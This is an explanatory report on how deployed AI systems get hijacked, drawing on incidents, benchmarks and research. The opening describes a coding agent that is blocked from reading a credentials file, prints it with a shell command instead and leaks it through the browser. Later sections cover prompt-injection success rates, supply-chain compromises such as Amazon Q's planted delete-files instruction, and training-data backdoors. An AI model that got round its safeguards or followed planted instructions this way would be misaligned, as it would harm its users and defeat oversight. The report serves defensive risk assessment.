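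The agent complied. By default it was not supposed to read the file that held the credentials, and its normal file-reading function blocked the attempt, so it printed the file's contents with a command instead. It then put the credentials into a web address and had the browser open it. Antigravity restricts the browser to a list of approved sites, but Google's default list included a site where anyone can create an address and record visits to it. The stolen data included credentials for a cloud account, which a thief could have kept using without the agent's help.

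A user watching closely might have stopped this. PromptArmor had accepted the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for human review. Antigravity also encourages users to run several agents in the background. Google warned users about data theft when they first opened the program, and PromptArmor gave that as its reason for publishing the problem without first reporting it privately. The warning is accurate, but it leaves users to guard against the risk while the default settings discourage them from checking the agent's work.

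PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI in suppliers' products, so it benefits from alarming examples. Its main attack worked only with the browser feature switched on, but the company says it found three other ways to extract data without that feature.

Independent evidence supports this. Google built Antigravity on code from another company's editor, Windsurf, which it licensed for about $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that flaws its author had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025 were still present in Google's product. Some let attackers use prompt injection to steal data or run commands on the user's computer. A customer who asked only about flaws reported to Google would have missed those reported to the sub-supplier half a year earlier.

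### Early measurements of how often attacks succeed

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible. To learn how often attacks work, researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A rate means little unless readers know how the test was designed, especially how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could adapt their attacks to the system.

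In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo, a widely used test that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each trial, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across an instruction planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed in advance, and each gets one attempt.

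In January 2025 NIST published experiments with AgentDojo on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST staff and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and tested them on another, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though they weren't designed for them.

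An attack that fails once may work later, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. When NIST repeated attacks on five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

These percentages describe a model from October 2024 and don't measure how a current model would perform. The gap between 11% and 81% is still instructive because both tests used the same model. A supplier that tested only with published attacks would have reported 11% in good faith.

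### A public contest in which attackers could adapt

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in hijacking AI agents, with support from AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Participants knew exactly what action they had to make the agent take and could see the conversation their text would go into. They also saw each agent's response and could revise their attack and try again.

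An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

Participants found at least one working attack on every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

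Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, since real attackers usually know less about their target. But the rates are too low for a buyer's purposes in one respect, because they exclude attacks that the agent's answer gave away, and being told does little to help a tenant whose refund has already gone to a thief. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those did not count for this reason.

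More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, resistance to attack correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation could have arisen by chance. The model's developer mattered more. CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the 2025 experiments, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help users choose between models. The supplier's choice of model is therefore a security decision, and buyers can reasonably ask about it.

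The competition also tested whether attacks carry over from one model to another. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can therefore practise on one system before attacking another. David C sensibly advises organisations to watch for failed actions, because attackers will probably have to refine their methods. But an attacker who had practised on another customer's copy of the same assistant might need only one email to the housing office, leaving no earlier failures for it to notice.

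### Results from the 2026 models

Models released during 2026 resist fixed attacks much better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, compares the company's model Beam with ten others on adapted versions of AgentDojo and a newer test. Every model faced the same planted message, which was written to look as if it came from the user and did not change in response to the model. On the AgentDojo version, with 949 trials per model, the attack succeeded in 3.1% of trials against Beam, none against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, and 43.4% against Inkling 1T.

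Reflection then added a short policy to the standing instructions, requiring the agent to treat everything its tools returned as data and to take orders only from the user. The success rate of this one attack fell to 0.3% for Beam and from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, with little effect on how well the models did their legitimate work. GPT-OSS-120B improved less and still failed in 5.2% of trials, and in 11.6% on the newer test.

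Reflection also commissioned a harder test from Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts on Beam seldom worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan tested the same model in different agent software, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.3% figure would underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

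Anthropic publishes its own results in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. The table gives figures from three 2026 cards, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder.

| Model | What the model was doing | Amount of testing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
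| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, against attacks that adapted | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browsing the web | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |

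Attack success rates have fallen sharply, and training accounts for much of the decline. But the rate also depends heavily on the job, as the rows for Opus 4.6 show. No attack succeeded when the model was coding in a restricted environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it worked through a screen and the attacker could keep trying. Anthropic says browsing agents are exposed because every page, advertisement and embedded document may carry an attack, and because a misled agent can do so much. A supplier's figure for coding is therefore poor evidence of how well an assistant that reads email will resist attack.

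If 129 independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That range applies only to attacks like those tested. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have since beaten defences whose developers had reported a rate of zero.

A buyer cannot calculate the success rate of repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate alone. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had carried the same independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within 20 tries about 98% of the time. The measured rate after 200 tries was only 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been very resistant while attacks succeeded quickly in others. Turning any of these rates into a yearly likelihood also requires an estimate of how often attackers will try.

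Figures also go out of date quickly. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Their card has its own section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A supplier may switch models several times during a contract, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

The housing office has another reason for caution, because most of these tests assume a trusted user who sets the task and an untrusted document that the agent reads while doing it. Reflection's policy depends on that division, since under it the user's request is the only trusted source of intent. The office's assistant has no such user. Its tasks arrive in the same emails as the attacks, so an instruction to ignore requests in emails would stop it from doing its job. The office would need a test that includes both emailed requests the assistant should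 carry out and ones it should refuse.

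## Control through accounts, software and updates

An attacker can take control of the housing office's AI assistant by getting the password to its account, controlling the computers that run it, or slipping a change into its next update. None of these attacks depends on how the model responds to text, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection against them. They also tend to start inside a company that the buyer doesn't run and may never have heard of.

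### Tokens that open customers' systems

To give an AI product access to a customer's records, an employee of the customer usually logs in once and approves a list of permissions. The record-keeping software then issues the supplier a token, a long string of characters that it accepts in place of a password. The supplier stores the token and presents it whenever the product needs data. A thief who copies the token can often use it from any computer until somebody cancels it. A supplier with a thousand customers may store all their tokens in one place.

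Drift was a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens for many of these companies' accounts with Salesforce, a service for storing sales and support records. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated the Drift breach. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, to download code and add a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the companies' tokens.

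*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts of Salesforce data ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen, who works for Google, put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700.

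One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), reconstructed the theft from its logs. The thief logged in on 12 August with the Drift connection's credential, and over the next few days counted the records and looked up how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had cancelled the tokens. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, because customers sometimes paste them into support requests. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

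Salesloft first said that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop. A customer that relied on Salesloft's first statement might have left some of those connections open.

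The main weakness was at the supplier, which lost the tokens. No flaw in Salesforce's own platform contributed. But buyers could partly limit what a stolen token could do. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses, so a customer whose systems accepted Drift's token only from those addresses should have been able to block the thief. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, along with giving each outside product the least access it needs, and writes that "we are responsible for the choice of tools we use".

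The thief used the tokens to query Salesforce directly and never gave Drift's AI chatbot any instructions, so this was a compromise of accounts rather than a takeover of the AI. The housing office could lose refunds in the same way if someone stole its supplier's credentials for the refund records, whatever the model's attack success rate.

Salesloft has since begun to retire Drift, as Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026) reported in March. In its announcement, Salesloft described this as a move to more advanced AI and didn't mention the breach. It referred Drift's customers to another company, 1mind, which it added as a sub-supplier in May 2026. It had already added two others since February. A buyer who reviewed Drift's sub-suppliers in January 2026 would have had an outdated list within weeks.

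### Flawed or exposed software that runs models

A model relies on other programs to spread the work across many computers, pass it requests and return its output. If one of these programs accepts commands from anyone who can reach it over a network, an attacker can run code on the computers behind the AI system. From there the attacker may be able to read stored credentials, replace the model or rewrite its standing instructions.

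Ray is a free framework, maintained by the company Anyscale, that developers use to spread AI work across groups of computers. Its interface for submitting jobs did not require a login. Anyscale said this was deliberate, because operators were supposed to run Ray only inside a trusted network, but many left it open to the internet. When security researchers reported the missing login as a vulnerability in 2023, Anyscale disputed that label.

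In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting this since at least September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo found thousands of exposed servers, many of them already compromised. The servers held database passwords and credentials for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. The attackers could have tampered with models on some of these machines, but Oligo mostly saw them use the computing power to generate cryptocurrency.

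The attacks continued after the publicity. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which compromised Ray servers searched for other exposed servers and infected them. The attackers distributed their code through GitLab, and when GitLab removed it they moved to GitHub. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. Not all of them were necessarily vulnerable, but the number of potential targets had grown. Ray's developers added an optional login around the same time.

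Anyscale has a point that the operators ignored its instructions, and exposing an unprotected control interface is a mistake whatever the software. But if thousands of operators make the same mistake, the default is a poor one, and an optional login helps only those who switch it on. The operator, which may be the supplier or a buyer that hosts its own models, therefore shares responsibility with the sub-supplier that wrote the software. The dispute also made the problem easier to miss, because some scanning tools leave out disputed vulnerabilities and could have given an operator a clean report on an open server.

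The housing office does not run such software. Its supplier or the model company might, but the office could not tell from its own network.

### Malicious updates and add-ons

Most software updates itself, installing new versions because they come from the usual source, often before anyone has looked at them. Add-ons work in much the same way, including program extensions, tools that let an AI agent use a service, and "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job). An attacker who gets a malicious change into a trusted channel can reach everyone who uses that channel.

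#### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that developers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code as an extension. In July 2025 an outsider got a malicious change into the extension's public source code. In its security bulletin, Amazon attributed this to an access token that had more permissions than it should have in the system that builds the extension. On 17 July Amazon released the altered code to customers as version 1.84.0.

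The planted text told the AI agent, in plain English, to delete the user's files and resources in Amazon's cloud. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer had suffered damage. It withdrew the version and issued a clean one. The person responsible told 404 Media that they had wanted to expose Amazon's poor security.

Customers had installed the extension more than 950,000 times, counting all versions, so fewer people than that will have received the bad version. The weakness was entirely the supplier's, in both the token's permissions and a release process that let the text through. If the code had worked, this would have been a large-scale takeover, with the agent using each developer's own permissions.

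#### Cursor and Fireworks AI

Cursor makes an AI code editor and runs a marketplace of extensions for it. On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which adds a coding agent to the editor, on the servers that delivered the marketplace's files. The altered copies were available for about eleven hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they gathered information about the developer's computer and tried to open a connection that could let the attacker in.

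The attack had started at a sub-supplier. Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, and on 6 October it found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, sets out how this led to the marketplace:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some of its stored data.
2. The attacker used the key to open a collection of "traces", which are records of what Cursor's coding agents had done.
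3. Nobody had removed the credentials that appeared in those traces.
4. One of those credentials let the attacker replace the extension.

Fireworks lost the key, but Cursor had decided what the key gave access to and had left working credentials in the traces. Those credentials were still usable 23 days after Fireworks noticed the intrusion. The developers could have done little, because the extension carried Anthropic's name and came from the marketplace they normally used. Nothing in the account of the attack suggests that Anthropic was at fault.

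The same breach reached other customers. According to David, Uber says that an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data and that its alerts never went off. The software company Notion says the exposed data included transcripts of conversations with its AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the attackers also reached customer data at Cursor. A company that runs models for others receives whatever data they send to the models, so one breach there can expose many organisations that have no contract with it.

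#### LiteLLM

Developers use LiteLLM, a free software library, to connect their programs to models from many different companies. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used a leaked master key, which nobody had cancelled, to steal the project's GitHub tokens, and then published a malicious release. The release, version 1.107.0, stole credentials and could download and run further code. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) adds that the malicious code ran whenever the programming language Python started, so installing the release was enough to trigger it, even if the developer never used LiteLLM.

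LiteLLM attracts thieves because it connects to several model companies and holds credentials for each of them, and criminals can resell that access. For most buyers, the weakness would lie with a sub-supplier not named in any contract. The housing office could find out whether it was affected only by asking its supplier whether the assistant used LiteLLM, and which version.

A buyer who waited a day before installing anything new would have avoided the altered Claude Code extension, but would also have gone a day without each urgent repair while attackers were already using the flaw. A short delay for new add-ons and routine updates, with an exception for urgent security fixes, seems a reasonable compromise. The housing office can't make that choice itself, because its supplier updates the assistant centrally.

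### Models with a hidden trigger

News reports on Cursor and LiteLLM use "backdoor" in its older sense of a hidden way into a computer. A backdoor in a model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so it can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

If somebody had planted a backdoor in the model behind the housing office's assistant, the assistant might handle tenants' emails properly for a year. Then an email containing an odd but harmless-looking phrase could cause it to move the refund of every tenant it can find to one account. The email need not contain any instruction that a filter could catch.

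An attacker can plant such a behaviour in several ways:

- **Poisoned training data.** The attacker publishes documents that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and a developer collects them from the internet along with everything else.
- **Further training.** The attacker takes an existing model, trains it a little more on poisoned examples and passes it on as the original or as an improved version.
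- **Direct changes to the weights.** Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Somebody with access to the place where a company stores or transfers a model can alter them.

A tampered model file can also do harm without a backdoor in the model, because some file formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the model. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and cyber agencies in several other countries, reports that such files continue to turn up on popular sharing sites and that the sites' security checks miss them. Developers can fairly easily avoid this problem by using formats that store only the weights. The guidance says these formats rarely have significant downsides.

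Nothing comparable exists for a backdoor in the weights themselves. Companies commonly verify a download with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A checksum would reveal that someone had swapped a model on its way to the supplier, but not that the model had a backdoor before the developer published it, because the official file then already contains the backdoor. The agencies make the same point about training data. Likewise, the lack of evidence of tampering at Hugging Face doesn't show whether the files people had uploaded there before the intrusion were safe.

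#### How many poisoned documents are enough

An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute contradicts researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. If that assumption were true, poisoning a large model would take a huge number of documents, because large models learn from enormous collections of text.

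They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then random words. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To check that the results weren't due to chance, they repeated each set-up several times, training 72 models in all.

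Poisoning a model with 100 documents did not work reliably, but 250 documents worked for every size of model, and almost anyone could write that many web pages. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, although it had learned from more than 20 times as much text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

The planted behaviour in the study was gibberish, which is a nuisance but gives the attacker no control. The researchers saw a similar pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. But they did not show that 250 web pages could make an AI agent move money. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the leading commercial models, which go through extensive later training that might weaken or remove a backdoor. An attacker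 would also have to get the documents into the training data, whereas the researchers put them there themselves.

The finding means that buyers can't rely on a model's size to protect it, but it doesn't show how likely a backdoor is in any particular product. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners state that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but their guidance doesn't name them. The guidance also gives no evidence that anyone has used a backdoor to take over a commercial AI system, whereas stolen tokens and malicious updates have affected hundreds of companies.

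If it did happen, the weakness would usually lie with the model's developer, who for most buyers is a sub-supplier. It would lie with the supplier if the supplier had fine-tuned the model on unchecked data, and it could even lie with the buyer. For example, if the housing office let its supplier fine-tune the assistant on old tenant emails, anybody who had written to the office could have contributed to the training data.

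### Whether takeover is ordinary cyber risk

A security manager might well conclude from these cases that the takeover of AI systems is an ordinary cyber risk. Organisations have dealt with stolen passwords and bad updates for decades, and they have staff, standards and budgets for doing so. A separate process for AI could duplicate that work or distract from it.

The cases give this view a good deal of support. Stolen, leaked or over-powerful credentials were central to the Drift, Amazon Q, Cursor and LiteLLM incidents, and ShadowRay began with systems that required no login. Any competent security team would recognise these problems and know the usual remedies. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners also say the security considerations for any new software still apply to AI.

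The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) argues, by contrast, that traditional measures alone cannot secure AI supply chains, mainly because of how models store information. Conventional software keeps sensitive information in particular places, while a neural network's knowledge is spread over a vast number of weights. An attacker can therefore alter the network's behaviour without leaving a suspicious line of code.

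Both positions are right about different routes, as the table shows.

| Route | What standard practice covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Limited permissions, restricted network addresses, regular replacement, quick cancellation | Credentials and personal data in prompts, transcripts and agent traces |
| Software that runs models | Logins, closed networks, scanning, prompt repairs | Little, if the organisation knows the software is there |
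| Updates and add-ons | Review of changes, signed releases, control over what staff install | Harmful instructions written in ordinary language |
| Models | Trusted sources, checksums, safe file formats | A backdoor that was in the model before its developer published it |

The second row, ShadowRay, best supports the manager's argument, because existing defences such as a closed network or a login would have been enough to stop it. But the number of exposed servers rose after the attacks were publicly reported, which shows that operators don't always apply the remedies they have.

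In the credentials row, AI mainly changes where the secrets are. A security team that knows to search source code and configuration files for passwords may not think to search a coding agent's traces, which in Cursor's case held working credentials, or a chatbot's old conversations. Extending existing searches to these records adds work, but of a familiar kind.

The Amazon Q incident is harder to fit into existing practice. Malware scanners look for harmful code, and a paragraph of English telling an agent to delete files is not code in the usual sense. A human reviewer would have understood the paragraph at once if one had read it. As more add-ons consist largely of written instructions, reviewers will have to read those instructions as carefully as they read programs and consider what an agent with the user's permissions would do in response.

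Standard practice for models protects the file but barely addresses what the model has learned. Testing helps only against triggers that someone thinks to try. The manager's view is therefore weakest here, although this route also has the least evidence of real attacks. The view is also weak on prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

Published research does not closely match this pattern of incidents. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks on AI agents and released their materials. Most of the evidence concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools, and the review lists supply chains among the areas that need more work. The review left out data poisoning studies that were not specific to agents, so it understates what researchers know about poisoning. Still,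 a buyer who asks for test results will find many more on planted text than on tampered add-ons.

The housing office could reasonably give most of this work to its existing security staff, as long as somebody tells them which accounts the assistant uses and what its supplier keeps. They would know how to ask about tokens and updates, but they couldn't tell whether the model has a backdoor, and the supplier probably couldn't either. For now, the office has to decide whether to let a model that nobody can fully check change a tenant's bank account details on its own.

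## What a captured system can be used for

The housing office bought its assistant to answer tenants' emails and keep their refund details up to date. An attacker who took control of it could search the case files for tenants who live alone, draft fraudulent letters or run computing jobs for outsiders. The office's description of the assistant's purpose is a poor guide to which of these uses are possible.

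### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act defines both terms, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the wording. A system's intended purpose is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use that the provider (roughly, the supplier) describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". For example, a caseworker might ask the assistant to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent, a use the supplier never offered but could easily foresee.

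It is less clear whether an attacker's use counts as foreseeable misuse. The definition mentions human behaviour without saying whose, so it could cover attackers, whose behaviour is fairly predictable. Gardhouse and colleagues treat hijacking somebody else's AI agent as a form of misuse, and they count the Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse among the relevant rules. But Article 15 of the Act deals with attackers separately, requiring high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance". A lawyer could argue that foreseeable misuse must therefore mean misuse by customers and their staff. The history of the idea gives this some support. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, describes intended purpose as typical of product safety law, which is concerned more with customers misusing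 a product than with criminals using it.

The broader reading seems better, because nothing in the definition excludes attackers and two legal duties can cover the same event. But the question is open. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish misuse from intended purpose, and their general principles do not mention attackers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

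Under the draft guidelines, if a supplier presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the supplier's marketing promotes it. This would make it harder for suppliers to avoid their duties by stating a narrow purpose, which Bertuzzi reported some were already trying to do. But the intended purpose would still depend on what the supplier tells its customers, and an attacker has no reason to abide by that.

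### Six kinds of unintended purpose

Attackers' goals are a separate question from how they get in. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, pairs five sources of risk with seven kinds of harm. A planted email could lead to stolen data, a corrupted memory or an unauthorised payment, and so could a tampered add-on. One of the five sources is the agent's own failings, with no attacker involved, so the other four give 28 combinations of attack and harm, not all equally likely.

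For a buyer, attackers' purposes fall into six groups:

| Purpose | What the attacker needs | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Access to the data and a way to get it out | Collecting health notes from case files |
| Deceiving people in the owner's name | A channel to people who trust the owner | Putting a false phone number in draft replies |
| Altering decisions or records | Permission to change something, or staff who rely on the system's advice | Moving refunds to another bank account |
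| Reaching other systems | Credentials, or the ability to run code or send messages | Finding passwords that somebody has emailed to the shared mailbox |
| Using computing power | The ability to give the model work | Running a stranger's tasks at the supplier's expense |
| Watching or harming people through devices | A camera, microphone, motor or lock | Nothing, because the assistant controls no devices |

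One takeover can serve several of these purposes. For example, a thief who had read a tenant's case file could write that tenant a much more convincing letter.

Deception can also be gradual. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine a hijacked agent that advises people on money or health. It keeps making helpful suggestions, but over many conversations it steers the user by stressing some facts over others and choosing moments when the user is vulnerable. A reviewer who checked any single answer might find nothing wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that attackers may hijack the agents AI companies use internally to steal models and code. Such an agent would have the same access as a trusted employee.

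### Stolen access to models

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack program that does its thinking on other people's AI models. Symantec's researchers had caught it with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, as reported by Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The program's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The scheme works as follows:

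1. The program looks for models that anyone on the internet can reach.
2. It gives the model a goal and a list of about 74 tools.
3. The model chooses each step, and the program's own tools carry it out against other victims. They break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install software that generates cryptocurrency.
4. This can continue for up to 100,000 steps without a person approving any of them.

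*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) quotes researchers who write that the stolen model "plans and drives the attack". The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous without risking an AI company closing their account.

This meets the three conditions for a takeover, since an unauthorised party directs the model at the owner's expense. The attackers don't need the owner's files, so even a model with no access to confidential information is worth capturing. Markovic lists hastily deployed internal test systems among the targets. Few organisations would assess the impact of a test system, because it isn't yet used for real work.

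The decoy did not run the attackers' tools, so Symantec's finding shows what they planned but not how often they succeeded. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside, but most were only probes. Some evidence comes from real systems, including an attacker whom Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed in June 2026 using an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a model-hosting program that requires no login by default. Sysdig once estimated that, in the worst case, stolen model access could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day.

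Some attackers break into computers and run their own model on them. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of installing a freely available model in cloud accounts it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its use. This kind of attack doesn't require the account owners to have an AI system, so it is theft of computing power rather than the takeover of an AI system.

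If attackers stole the credential that the housing office's supplier uses with the model company, the supplier would get the bill. If the supplier then reached its spending limit, the office might notice only that its assistant had stopped working. Most of the harm would fall on strangers whose websites the attackers broke into, and an assessment that considered only tenants would miss them.

### The hijacked vacuum cleaners

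Attackers can misuse even an AI system with a modest purpose, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In May 2024, strangers took control of at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in American homes within a week, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. They used the machines' speakers, cameras and remote controls.

One of the owners was Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota. He was watching television with his family when the vacuum made a noise like "a broken-up radio signal", according to Global News, citing a report by ABC, the Australian broadcaster. Swenson reset the machine. The voice came back shouting racial slurs, and he switched the vacuum off, Digital Trends reports.

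People disagree about how the attackers got in. Android Authority reports that researchers had already told Ecovacs about significant security flaws. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) reports that the company blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. ABC's journalists showed that a break-in without a stolen password was at least plausible. *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Loosley, 2024) reproduces the opening of their report, in which they describe taking photographs through an Ecovacs vacuum with the owner's consent and without entering the building.

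The OECD's monitor classifies the vacuum as an AI system because it navigates by itself, but the attackers had little use for that ability, since they could steer it remotely. They could frighten a family because the vacuum had a camera, a speaker and wheels, and was in the living room.

Other brands have had similar flaws since. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, February 2026) describes one that exposed live video, sound and home maps from thousands of devices. DJI has fixed it. *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, July 2026) reports a flaw affecting millions of devices that could expose cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. An intruder with the Wi-Fi password could then reach other devices in the home.

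### Adversarial reprogramming

The vacuum's attackers used functions its makers had built in. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), three Google researchers, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, showed that an attacker could also make a model do a task nobody had trained it to do. They worked with six image classifiers that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "ostrich" or "white shark". One task they wanted the classifiers to do instead was counting white squares in a small picture.

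They left the classifiers unchanged and altered only the input. They placed the small picture in the middle of a large one and filled the surrounding frame with a pattern of coloured pixels. They also decided in advance what each label would mean, so that "white shark" stood for three squares. If *f* is the classifier and *g* is the attacker's task, the aim is to find two conversions, *in* and *out*, so that for any small picture *x*

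*out*(*f*(*in*(*x*))) = *g*(*x*)

Here *in* adds the frame and *out* translates the label into an answer. To find the pattern, they adjusted the frame's values, *W*, to minimise

−log *P*(labels for the right answer | framed picture) + λ‖*W*‖²

The first part gets smaller as the classifier gives the right labels a higher probability. The second discourages extreme values so that the frame also works on new pictures. A single good frame for a given classifier and task worked for every picture.

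| New task | Accuracy across the six classifiers |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Reading digits after shuffling their pixels | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 58.6% to 69.1% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on any of these tasks. The shuffled digits looked like noise, so the classifiers were not relying on a resemblance to ordinary photographs. Training did matter. When the researchers tried to reprogram untrained versions of the same networks to read digits, five of the six reached only 10% to 45%. They suggested that the random weights might simply have been badly scaled, a question that *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) later took up. Training a model on misleading images, a common defence, hardly helped.

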